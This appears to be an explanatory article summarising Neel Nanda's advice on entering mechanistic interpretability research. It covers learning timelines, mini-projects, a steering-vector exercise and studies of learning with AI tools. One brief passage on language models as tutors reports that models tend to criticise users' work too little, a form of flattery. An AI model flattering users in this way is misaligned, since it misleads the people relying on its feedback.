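# Neel Nanda's advice to AI safety newcomers: read less and start projects sooner

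## What does Nanda advise, and why does he think newcomers read too much?

Neel Nanda is a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and since 2022 he has written guides for people who want to do the same kind of work. He advises them to spend at most a month studying the minimum they need, then learn the rest by doing small research projects.

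Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models through their internals, which are their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Researchers with a copy of the model can see all of these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean, because nobody chose them. Training makes an enormous number of small adjustments to improve a network's answers, and people have to work out afterwards what structure resulted. Nanda compares the field to biology, which also studies things that developed gradually without anyone designing them.

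Nanda came to the field around 2021 and worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, who more or less founded the field. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, interviewed him in July 2025, when he was 26. He has a mathematics degree and no PhD, and thinks his career would have gone much worse if he had tried to get one, which is relevant to his advice that others study less.

Much of Nanda's experience with beginners comes from MATS, a mentoring programme in which newcomers do AI safety research under an established researcher. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that summer's cohort has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and Nanda has supervised about 60 people in the programme so far. Fellows work full-time for about three months and meet their mentor at least once a week. The programme pays them, and its August 2026 call for applications invites technical researchers with no background in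 machine learning. Nanda also often mentions ARENA, a free set of coding tutorials that covers interpretability.

### The advice, and the mistake behind it

Nanda's fullest statement of this advice is a guide dated 2 September 2025. He advises newcomers to learn the basics as quickly as they can, within a month at most, and then learn by doing research. The month means about 200 hours of full-time work, so people with jobs can take longer and people with a head start should take less. He tells newcomers not to expect to feel finished by then. They should then do throwaway projects of a few days each, and longer ones later.

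In the guide, Nanda describes the mistake as spending months reading papers before writing any code. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people feel they must read "at least 20 papers before they do anything". He sees this most in people with an academic background, which makes sense because many degrees teach people to begin with a literature review.

Nanda still wants newcomers to read at least one paper closely and in full, write a summary of it, and be able to explain its motivation. He wants them to skim most other papers and to mix reading with coding from the start. He objects to treating reading as a stage that people must complete before they work with a model.

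### Why he thinks so

The reason Nanda repeats most often is that mechanistic interpretability is an empirical science. Researchers have little theory for predicting what a model is doing, so they run experiments to find out. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that newcomers might get by without a deep understanding of how machine learning works, Nanda answered that nobody has one, because it is an unsolved research problem. In 2022 he described his own routine as running an experiment, plotting the data, staring at it, being confused, coming up with more hypotheses and repeating the process. Someone reading a paper learns the results of that process but gets no practice at it. This argument depends on beginners lacking practice more than knowledge, which is plausible for the people he has in mind, who already know basic Python and some machine learning, but much less plausible for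 someone who knows neither.

He also calls it "a very shallow field", by which he means that a person needs few concepts before they can follow current papers. His own list of essential techniques bears this out, since it has four entries:

- activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output;
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect from the activations whether some concept is present;
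- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components that people can (ideally) interpret one at a time;
- maximum activating examples, which are the texts that set off a given part of the model most strongly.

He asks newcomers to understand these concepts well enough to code them, with help, on a small model. A month seems like enough time for that. This assumes that the concepts don't build on each other. In much of pure mathematics they do, so a student who skips one course can't follow the next. If interpretability were like that, it might make sense to read 20 papers before starting a project.

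Nanda thinks that mathematics is where people most overestimate what they need to know before starting. He meets mathematically inclined people who believe they need a mathematics degree to work on AI safety, and he suspects they assume that systems this impressive must contain a lot of clever ideas. He replies that the main lesson of the past decade is that simple ideas work when developers put enough computing power behind them. Newcomers need some kind of technical fluency, but little specific knowledge. Linear algebra matters a great deal, though they need to be fluent in it rather than know a stock of theorems. Beyond that, he has used almost nothing except basic probability, a little information theory and some vector calculus. Wiblin pointed out that this is easy to say for someone who competed at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nanda partly agreed. He said that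 being quick with abstract ideas helps, and that the Olympiads and his degree sharpened that in him, but he knows people with quite different backgrounds who are excellent at it.

Someone who reads 20 papers before running an experiment also absorbs errors and fads with little basis for doubting them. This drawback follows from points Nanda makes elsewhere in the 2025 guide. He regards many papers as misleading or simply false, and is sure that at least one he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially wrong. He also warns that the field has fads, and that people catching up from the literature often start on lines of work that experienced researchers have already dropped. His examples include some of his own best-known work, on small models trained to do arithmetic.

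Newcomers can realistically start projects early because small experiments are fast and cheap. Nanda said in 2022 that a person with the basics should be able to run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes, where ordinary machine learning often takes hours or days. In the interview he said that a free Colab notebook, a coding page in the browser that runs on Google's computers, is enough to start with. This short feedback loop lets beginners try many ideas in an afternoon and learn quickly from the ones that fail. The argument holds only for small models and modest questions, because people have much better reason to read first and choose carefully when each attempt takes a week and costs a lot. Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, and says that free notebooks become very limiting before long.

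Nanda also claims that a project is a better guide to what to study than a syllabus. A person who is trying to get an experiment to work finds out which concept they are missing, goes back and learns it, and remembers it because they had a use for it. Nanda is happy for people to pause a project for half a day to learn some background. This argument assumes that people notice their gaps. Some gaps are obvious because the code crashes or the result makes no sense, but others lead to a tidy plot and a wrong conclusion. Nanda counts spotting one's own subtle confusions among the skills that take longest to learn, so beginners are the least able to notice these gaps. More reading might not fix that, but a mentor probably would.

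His last reason is temperament: the sort of people who are drawn to AI safety risk spending all their time looking for the optimal thing to do and never doing anything. He gave this warning to a recent graduate, setting out alone in the field, who had asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing between research areas before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. Many newcomers spend a weekend on a small project for his MATS application, and he expects that this teaches them more about whether they want to do the work than reading and thinking would. The graduate recognised the tendency he described, and told him about following links from one piece of advice to the next, each of which seemed to recommend something else.

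That reply assumes that a trial takes little time and that people can move on to something else afterwards. A weekend is short, but the second assumption is less certain. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people easily learn about interpretability, conclude that it is wonderful and never look at another area. He wants them to try several.

All of these reasons rest on what Nanda has seen while supervising people, and nobody has run a trial comparing newcomers who read for three months with newcomers who don't. His sample is also unusual. For his cohort starting in autumn 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*). The top 32 or so went on to five weeks of paid online exploration, and about eight of those to the main programme. He reports that people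 new to the field often produce papers for leading conferences after three or four months of this kind of supervision. But he picked them for doing well at a short project with little preparation, then gave them weekly mentoring. Their success shows that people like that don't need long preliminary reading, but it is weaker evidence about somebody working alone who would have failed the application.

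### How the advice hardened between 2022 and 2025

Nanda was making this point before he set the one-month limit. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, he and his co-author Jess Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need, and that this puts them off changing fields. Their list covers linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, a rough grounding in machine learning, and a thorough understanding of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Someone starting from nothing would need many months to learn all this, but after that Nanda and Smith tell readers to jump in without collecting every skill that would be nice to have.

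*Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's index of his posts on the subject, dates that guide to 24 October 2022 and its successor, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, to 25 December 2022. In the December guide, he asks people to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models, which leaves up to two thirds for reading and is a long way from his later tone. He sets no deadline for the basics, and readers move on once they can do certain things, such as training a small network to recognise handwritten digits or following about 80% of the solutions in a tutorial. They can then build on a paper, work on an open problem, or read around the field in what he calls a literature review. Even on the reading route, he wanted people to write code as they went and to understand a few papers deeply. He already warned that it is very easy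 to overestimate the prerequisites, and advised people to move on when in doubt.

A month later, Nanda wrote a much shorter version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, for participants in a weekend hackathon in January 2023. He told them to watch one video, skim one demonstration of the software, copy it into a free notebook, choose a problem from a list and begin. He hoped the guide would also be useful to people with more than a weekend.

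By September 2025, Nanda no longer recommended a literature review as a way into the field, and he had replaced tests of competence with deadlines for studying. This is an important change because a test of competence lets an anxious person keep studying, since there is always some part of the tutorial they have not quite understood, whereas a deadline makes them stop. By then Nanda had watched dozens of beginners at work, the tutorials had improved, and language models had become good enough to fill in missing background on demand. All of these probably contributed to the change, but there is no obvious way to tell how much each mattered.

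His view of which research is worth doing also changed over these years. He entered the field hoping that researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. By the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours he no longer expected that, and he takes the same position in the September guide. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes how the DeepMind team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to problems that bear directly on safety. His description of his 2026 MATS stream is consistent with this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. If anything, these changes strengthen the case against long preparation, since a newcomer who had spent a year mastering the older programme would have found both teams moving away from it.

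### Whom the advice is for

Nanda writes for people entering mechanistic interpretability, and his reasons fit that field unusually well. When asked whether it was a bit like a trade that people learn by practising, he said he thought this was true of much of machine learning, and perhaps especially of interpretability. Others say similar things about the wider field. In *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, Morris (2026) says it is possible to read too many papers and advises people to attempt a solution first, then turn to the literature when they run out of ideas, though he also insists that nobody becomes a researcher by building alone. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) sums up the advice she received as "Do things".

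The argument that feedback is quick and easy to get mostly doesn't apply to AI safety work that does not consist of experiments, such as policy or mathematical theory. In his answer to the graduate, Nanda himself makes one exception, for people whose main concern is to think hard about theories of change, meaning the ways in which a line of research might make AI safer. He thinks trying things out helps them less, and he considers it pretty valuable for them to understand the key recent papers in each area. Someone who spends a weekend working with a small model can find out whether they enjoy interpretability, but not whether it matters more than the alternatives.

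The guide only prepares people for independent research. Nanda says this preparation is often good enough for academic labs, but most industry labs expect considerably stronger engineering, which takes much longer than a month to learn. When he calls something a mistake, he means that he often sees people do it and thinks it serves them badly, not that there is only one right way to learn research.

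## How does a newcomer carry out the advice?

Nanda's September 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, divides the work into three stages and sets a time limit for each. Newcomers first spend a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on mini-projects, which are throwaway research projects of one to five days. After that they work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint they decide whether to continue the project or switch to another, and Nanda advises switching unless the project is going really well.

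Someone who does this full-time and spends the whole month on tutorials therefore begins their first sprint after six to eight weeks, and could commit to a longer project after about ten. If a month is 200 hours, the tutorials take 200 hours and the mini-projects another 100 to 200, so someone with a job and ten free hours a week needs 30 to 40 weeks to reach the first sprint. It probably makes sense for part-timers to try a mini-project well before the 200 hours are up, because 20 weeks of tutorials is a long time to go without doing any research.

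Nanda trains people in a similar way. In the online phase of his autumn 2025 MATS cohort, he scheduled three part-time weeks of preparation, including mini-projects, and then a two-week sprint in pairs. He announced another five-week online phase in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). He reports that the median participant rates this phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. That is encouraging, though the participants had competed for a place.

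### The month of basics, and what to read

During the month, newcomers write a simple transformer themselves, similar to GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019). They also learn one software library for reading and changing activations. Nanda suggests TransformerLens for models of up to about nine billion parameters and nnsight for larger ones. ARENA contains far more material than anyone needs at this point, so he picks out the essential opening sections of its chapter on interpretability basics. He would let people skip the part on training sparse autoencoders, since they only need to use ones that others have trained. They should be able to explain the core of each technique to a friend.

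Nanda recommends skimming most papers and studying a few closely, which he calls a "barbell strategy". In his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he sorts the parts of papers as well as the papers themselves. Many entries list what to "deeply engage with" and what to "skim or skip". For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a long Anthropic paper, he wants people to work through the overview and the account of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words). He tells them to skim or skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, which he considers the worst value for effort in the paper. He thinks his own summary of a sentence or so contains the key information from two follow-ups to a well-known paper on editing facts in models.

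It is safer for newcomers to copy this way of reading than to follow the list itself. In 2024 Nanda called sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the field, and a year later he described small refinements of them as a fad that was nearly over. He has since written that the list badly needs an update. Some entries will age better than others, such as the cases he likes where researchers published an exciting result and others then found the flaw. For one of these, he asks readers to find the flaw themselves and puts his answer in a simple cipher so they don't see it by accident.

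### Fast skills first

Nanda advises newcomers who have started projects to learn skills in order of the length of their feedback loops, meaning the time between trying something and learning whether it worked.

| Time to feedback | Example of a skill |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing an experiment and finding the bugs in it |
| Days | Exploring a puzzle without getting stuck |
| Weeks | Deciding which experiment to run next, or when to drop a project |
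| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

In *My research process*, a 2025 series of posts, Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training, which needs many examples to improve. Someone debugging experiments might get ten corrections in a day, while someone who has to wait three months to learn whether a project was a good choice gets four a year. It makes sense to start with the skills that give quick feedback, especially since a person who can't run an experiment properly won't find out whether their idea was any good.

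Nanda describes research as a cycle of choosing a problem, exploring it, testing a hypothesis and writing up the result. He wants newcomers to concentrate on exploring and testing in their mini-projects. Exploring often takes more than half of a project, and people new to it tend to feel they are failing because they have no plan, but he tells them they don't need one. He advises them to try to make a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick enough, and to look for a faster alternative before starting anything that takes more than half an hour. When they are stuck, they can set a timer for five minutes and list things they are curious about.

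A reader who commented on *My research process* said they first became passable at writing up, then at testing, then at exploring, and finally at finding ideas. This order supports leaving ideas until last, but suggests that some people could practise writing up earlier than Nanda proposes.

Quick results can still mislead beginners, who have not yet learned to spot their own subtle confusions. Nanda advises them to spend five minutes before each test listing the ways their hypothesis could be false, which probably catches the obvious mistakes.

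### Borrowing research taste

Research taste is the trained intuition for which problems, experiments and results are promising. It is among the slowest things to learn, but newcomers need some of it straight away to choose a project, so Nanda tells them to rely on other people's taste.

A newcomer can start by extending a published paper, which already has an answerable question and a method that works. Nanda's suggestions include *Refusal is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper he supervised. In it, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. A newcomer can reproduce the result and then try the method on a different model, which is easy because they can reuse the data. Applying the method to something other than refusal is harder because they have to build a new dataset. When a commenter on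 the guide asked how a beginner can tell whether a question is new or already obvious, Nanda replied that beginners shouldn't care about that when starting out.

A mentor can share their research taste more directly, by suggesting a problem, saying which experiment matters most, or pressing a newcomer to abandon a direction that isn't working. Nanda writes that when he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He also wants newcomers to learn how their mentor makes decisions. He suggests that they write down the answer they expect before asking a question, ask why if the mentor's answer differs, and then paraphrase the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the paraphrase. A newcomer who brings ten questions to a meeting gets feedback on ten predictions that week, while their own projects might take years to provide as much.

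Learning from a mentor works only as well as the mentor's judgement, and Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste. People without a mentor can practise on papers by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then checking. Papers mostly report things that worked, so someone who learns only from them will overestimate how often projects succeed.

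Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people looking for a mentor tend to write to the most prominent person in an area, who is the least likely to reply. He recommends writing instead to first authors and people who joined a team in the past six months, because they have more time and still know much more than a newcomer. In the guide, he adds that it is better to start with a question about their paper than with a request for mentoring.

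### An example: making a model happier

In one exercise from the month of basics, the newcomer makes a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda lists steering vectors as nice to know rather than essential, but making one teaches most of the practical skills that a mini-project needs, including how to read activations, change them and measure what happens.

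The newcomer asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and runs all of them through a small model such as GPT-2 Small. For each prompt they record the activations halfway through the model and average them over the tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. Call these averages h₁ to h₃₂ for the happy prompts and s₁ to s₃₂ for the sad ones. The steering vector is the difference between the two means:

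v = (h₁ + … + h₃₂)/32 − (s₁ + … + s₃₂)/32

Because both sets of prompts are in English and have similar grammar, much of what the model computes about them is the same and cancels out. The remainder should mostly concern happiness if the prompts don't differ in some other way. If all the happy prompts were about weddings, v would push the model towards weddings too.

While the model writes its response to a new prompt, the newcomer replaces each activation a at that same halfway point with

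a′ = a + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α should make the text sadder. A second language model then rates how happy each response seems. Researchers use the same method on much larger models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a difference of means at layer 40, includes a run at α = 0 as a control, and always selects the model's most likely next token so that randomness doesn't affect the comparison.

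An activation in GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the mean activation is (4, 5) for the happy prompts and (1, 1) for the sad ones, so v = (3, 4). A neutral sentence has the activation (2, 1). Setting α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), between the sad and happy means, while α = 2 moves it to (8, 9), far beyond the happy mean. The later layers then receive numbers unlike any they handled in training, and the model may produce incoherent text.

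Nanda tells people to leave out the first token of each prompt when computing the averages. Its activation is often very large, and it behaves oddly because models tend to attend to it by default. In the invented example, suppose the first token's activation were (200, 0) in every prompt. It would add 40 to the first number of the average for a five-token prompt, but only 25 for an eight-token prompt. If the happy prompts were the shorter ones, that difference of 15 would be much larger than the 3 from happiness, and v would mostly measure prompt length.

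He also tells them to try many values of α, because the model's behaviour varies a lot with it. In theory, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the chance that the target concept appears rises along an S-shaped curve as α grows. But fluency suffers. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a difference-of-means vector from 0.2 to 0.4 on a model with 2.8 billion parameters raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the concept score was higher still, but the output was incoherent. A newcomer who rates only happiness could easily pick an α that makes the model write "joy" over and over, so they should rate fluency as well.

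Trying the values out seems unavoidable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful link between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well steering worked. Copying α from another project doesn't help much either, because, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out, the same raw number amounts to a different push in each model. The choice of layer also matters.

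### Turning the exercise into a mini-project

The newcomer has finished the exercise once the happiness score goes up, and can turn it into research by asking whether v achieved anything that a cruder method wouldn't have.

The obvious alternative is to tell the model to be happy. Nanda says that anyone who wants others to use their steering vector has to show that it works better than changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Another useful comparison is a random vector of the same length as v, which tests whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. In the invented example, v has length 5, so (−4, 3) could be used. Nanda mentions a published method for making models unlearn information, which was first explained as the effect of a meaningful steering vector. Later work found that the vector was so large that it broke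 the model, and that a random one worked just as well.

GPT-2 Small is a poor choice for this comparison because it wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the plain instruction would lose for that reason alone. With a small chat model, the newcomer could write 40 fresh prompts and collect responses under four conditions: no change, the instruction, v, and several random vectors. They would use half of the prompts to choose α and the wording of the instruction, taking similar care over both, and report results only on the other half. The model that rates the responses shouldn't be told which condition produced them. The newcomer should also count the prompts on which v made the response less happy, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does for other behaviours, because the average can rise even when steering backfires on many prompts.

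If the random vectors raise happiness as much as v does, the direction of v doesn't matter and the exercise was misleading. If v works better than the random vectors but worse than the instruction, the newcomer has found a direction that does affect happiness, but a poor tool for making a chatbot cheerful. If v works better than both, they should look for a mistake before trusting the result, since Nanda thinks exciting results are more likely to be false than dull ones.

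Published results don't settle which of these to expect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was the best way to steer models towards a given topic, but a new steering method beat prompting on a test of emotion in all three models. That method also beat plain differences of means throughout, so the newcomer's simple version of v might well do worse. The project meets about all the requirements for a mini-project, since it should fit into five days and the answer is unknown at the start.

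### When to switch, and what to write down

In a mini-project, Nanda tells people to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can pick another problem if two or three approaches lead nowhere. In the longer projects that follow, he tells them to change their approach after five hours of learning nothing, and to seriously consider working on something else after two days. Bad news counts as learning, such as the discovery that a random vector works as well as v. He gives no evidence for these numbers, and slightly different ones would probably work as well. Their main use is to make people consider a change before they become attached to a project.

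Some people need the opposite advice. In *My research process*, Nanda warns that those who keep switching without exploring anything properly will learn nothing, and he asks readers to identify which way they tend to err and ignore advice meant for others. He wants newcomers to become more ambitious gradually. During sprints, they start practising the slower skills, for instance by listing at least 20 research ideas in an hour and rating them before seeing a mentor's ratings. They also start writing up the sprints that went well, because public work is the best evidence of ability they can offer a mentor or employer.

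Every mini-project and sprint ends with a post-mortem, a written review of what worked, what failed and what to change. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour on it after a mini-project, and an hour or two after a sprint, before deciding whether to continue or switch. He also suggests that people write down their reasons when they choose an experiment, so that they can later compare those reasons with what happened. A newcomer whose last four reviews all describe projects abandoned within a few hours can see that they tend to give up too early.

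The review is most useful when it is specific. After the happiness project, a newcomer could write "I lost a day rating 40 prompts at a single value of α, so next time I'll try six values on five prompts first". A lesson like "be more careful" would be too vague to act on.

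## How should a newcomer learn with language models?

A newcomer who meets a mentor once a week, or has none, needs to get most of their corrections elsewhere, and Nanda recommends language models for this. He thinks they seldom match an expert but often beat a beginner, so they make a new field easier to enter. He told 80,000 Hours that language models, like junior people, aren't perfectly reliable.

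Nanda wants newcomers to use a language model as a tutor while they are learning, and to have it write much of the code once they are doing research. This rule is hard to apply to mini-projects, because they are research that people do to learn.

### Getting corrections from a model

Nanda thinks people use models too passively. They ask for a summary of a paper and find it clear, but can't tell whether they have understood the paper. He advises them to write their own summary every time they read a paper or meet a new concept, then ask the model what they got wrong. He also suggests asking for exercises, such as a program with blank functions to fill in and tests that check the answers.

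Models give better answers when the relevant material is in their context, the text they process along with the question. Nanda therefore tells newcomers to paste in the paper they are asking about or the source code of the library they are using. Otherwise the model relies on what it retained from training, which may be patchy for a specialised library. Newcomers who worry that a model is making things up can ask it for supporting quotations, then check that these appear in the paper.

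Models also tend to criticise the user's own work too little. Nanda counters this with an anti-sycophancy prompt, which is worded so that criticism is the pleasing response. The newcomer might say that a friend wrote the explanation and will be offended by anything less than brutal honesty. In a harsher version, the newcomer says that "some moron" wrote it. Nanda warns against using this on work people are emotionally invested in. When he asked for feedback on a blog post, the response had sections called "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance".

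To check a model's answer, Nanda pastes it into a second model, ideally from a different company, and asks for the flaws. Wiblin, his interviewer, has found that different models rarely invent the same wrong detail. Their agreement is less reassuring if both repeat a mistake from a published paper.

The second model may also invent flaws, which Nanda considers "the right problem to have". This is a bigger problem for beginners, who often can't tell an invented flaw from a real one. They could try the same prompt on a passage they know to be correct and see how many flaws the model finds.

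### An example: what activation patching shows

Suppose a newcomer has just learned activation patching. They give a small model the text "The capital of Poland is", and it answers Warsaw. They then run it on "The capital of France is" and record the activation at the word "France", halfway through the model. When they replace the activation at "Poland" in the first run with this one, the answer changes to Paris. They conclude that the middle of the model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

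The newcomer pastes this explanation into a chat, along with a survey of interpretability techniques, and says that a friend wants blunt feedback on the explanation. A good reply would accept the description of the method but reject the conclusion. Copying the activation at the very start of the model, before the model has looked anything up, would also change the answer to Paris. The activation there represents little more than the word itself, so copying it would have the same effect as typing "France" instead of "Poland". The experiment shows that the copied activation carries enough information to change the answer, but it doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

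The newcomer corrects the explanation and asks for an exercise on the same point. The exercise might be to predict what happens if they make the copy at each layer in turn, first at the country's name and then at the final word, "is". At the country's name, copying should work in the early layers but not in the late ones, because by then the model being studied has moved the information to the final word, where it produces its answer. At the final word, they should see the opposite. The newcomer can test these predictions in a few minutes, so they don't have to rely on what the language model tells them.

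### Learning and producing

Nanda tells newcomers working through tutorials such as ARENA to use only a chatbot in the browser, and only as a tutor. They should write the code themselves, ask for help when stuck, and never paste in the model's code. He gives similar advice for learning any new library.

He thinks anyone who writes research code without a model is making a mistake. In 2025 he recommended Cursor, a code editor with a model that can explain, edit or write code. He was less keen on agents such as Claude Code, which write and run whole programs from a short instruction. He considered them useful for throwaway code and first drafts but bad for learning, partly because Cursor made it easier to read what the model had written. If a model wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case the model introduced a bug.

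In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from 12 months earlier, and he attributed a good chunk of the improvement to better language models. This is weak evidence that models help people learn. He was comparing different people, he had gained six months of practice at supervising, and he gave no measure of the improvement. The scholars had also used models to do the work he was judging, and better models can improve that work without teaching the scholars anything. A fairer test would measure what people can do once they stop using the model.

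### What people learned in controlled trials

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes such a test with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes, and others also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. The rest had a version of GPT-4 with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

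Compared with textbooks alone, the ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores. Students who had used the ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that the ordinary chat did harm mainly because students used it as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chat gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its errors in reasoning, by far the most common kind, had no clear effect on exam scores. A more accurate model wouldn't stop students from relying on it this way, and might tempt them to do it more.

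Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller had better results with a chatbot they designed for a Harvard physics course. The 194 students they studied learned perhaps twice as much with the chatbot as in a class where they worked through problems together, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). KQED reports that Kestin gave the chatbot the feedback notes he had planned to use in class and told it to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. The study compared the chatbot with a class, so it doesn't show that the students learned more than they would have from doing the same problems alone with a book.

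In both studies, a teacher gave the chatbot reliable material and told it to make students think first. Newcomers can do something similar with ARENA by pasting an exercise and its solution into a chat and asking for one hint at a time. This takes some discipline, because they can ask for the full answer whenever they get impatient.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people more like Nanda's readers. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The average score was 50% for those who had used the assistant and 67% for those who hadn't, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. People with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be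 due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, one of the first skills Nanda wants newcomers to learn. The median programmer without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing these errors themselves.

Scores also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
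|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, so they learned about as much as the people without an assistant. The groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) has the same problem, as it is an observational study in which the strongest students tended to use AI to explore and understand code.

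Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who pasted the assistant's code and people who retyped it. Nanda's ban on pasting therefore probably helps only if newcomers work out the code themselves instead of retyping it from the chat window.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared two roles for a model that are similar to Nanda's. They asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

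Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete programs. When the researchers adjusted for that, these students did worse, though students still preferred the agent. Students who pasted the task straight into the prompt or accepted the agent's edits automatically had lower comprehension.

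These trials support Nanda's rule for tutorials. They also suggest that newcomers should apply much of it to mini-projects, where the learning matters more than the result. In the happiness project, a newcomer could let a language model write the plotting code and the calls to the model that rates responses. They would themselves write the code that records and changes activations, since the project is meant to teach that. The trials can't show what happens to somebody who relies on models for a year. Shen and Tamkin's whole session took about an hour, and they point out that people ideally develop skills over months or years.

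### When an agent could finish the project

Nanda expected his advice about language models to go out of date quickly. In July 2025 he suggested treating the models like "a bunch of not-very-competent interns", and in September he recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Their developers have since released much stronger models.

Some of Nanda's techniques will last longer than others. Cross-checking answers matters less as models make fewer mistakes, and in 2025 he already often skipped checking for invented claims. Explaining a paper back to a model remains useful, because people using better models can still think they have understood something when they haven't. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, but it compared only 3.5 and 4, which are both very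 old now.

Agents can now do much more of a newcomer's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for a model to complete it half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A skilled person would need more than three working days for a 27-hour task, and a beginner would need longer, so an agent could probably finish many mini-projects.

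The newcomer can still learn from such a project, because nobody needed the result. Students likewise learn from solving textbook problems that have answers in the back. It is less clear that newcomers should still practise the same skills. If agents write and debug the experiments, newcomers might learn more by running several projects a week and practising skills that take longer to develop, such as deciding what to try next.

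This argument is reasonable and probably gets stronger as a newcomer gains experience. But somebody has to notice when an agent's results are wrong, and the trials suggest that people who let a model write their code get worse at noticing. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) also found that AI helped developers with a medium understanding of a program complete changes that others failed to make without it. Understanding the program and planning the change remained difficult even with AI. So it makes sense for newcomers to do most of their first few projects by hand and give agents more of the work later.

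They could also do a project twice, first by hand and then by having an agent reproduce it without seeing their solution. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto did this to learn how to use agents (Willison, 2026), but it would also help newcomers check their own research. If a newcomer finds that the steering vector raises happiness more than random vectors do, but the agent finds no difference, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. Looking for the mistake would be good practice at debugging.

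Nanda calls good public work a newcomer's best credential, but agents have made finished work weaker evidence of skill. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, among students with the chatbot, those who knew more about web development did better on the first task. With the agent, nearly everyone did well, so the finished code was poor evidence of how much each student knew. In both groups, the more knowledgeable students still understood their code better. An employer would therefore learn more by asking applicants about their projects than by looking only at the results.

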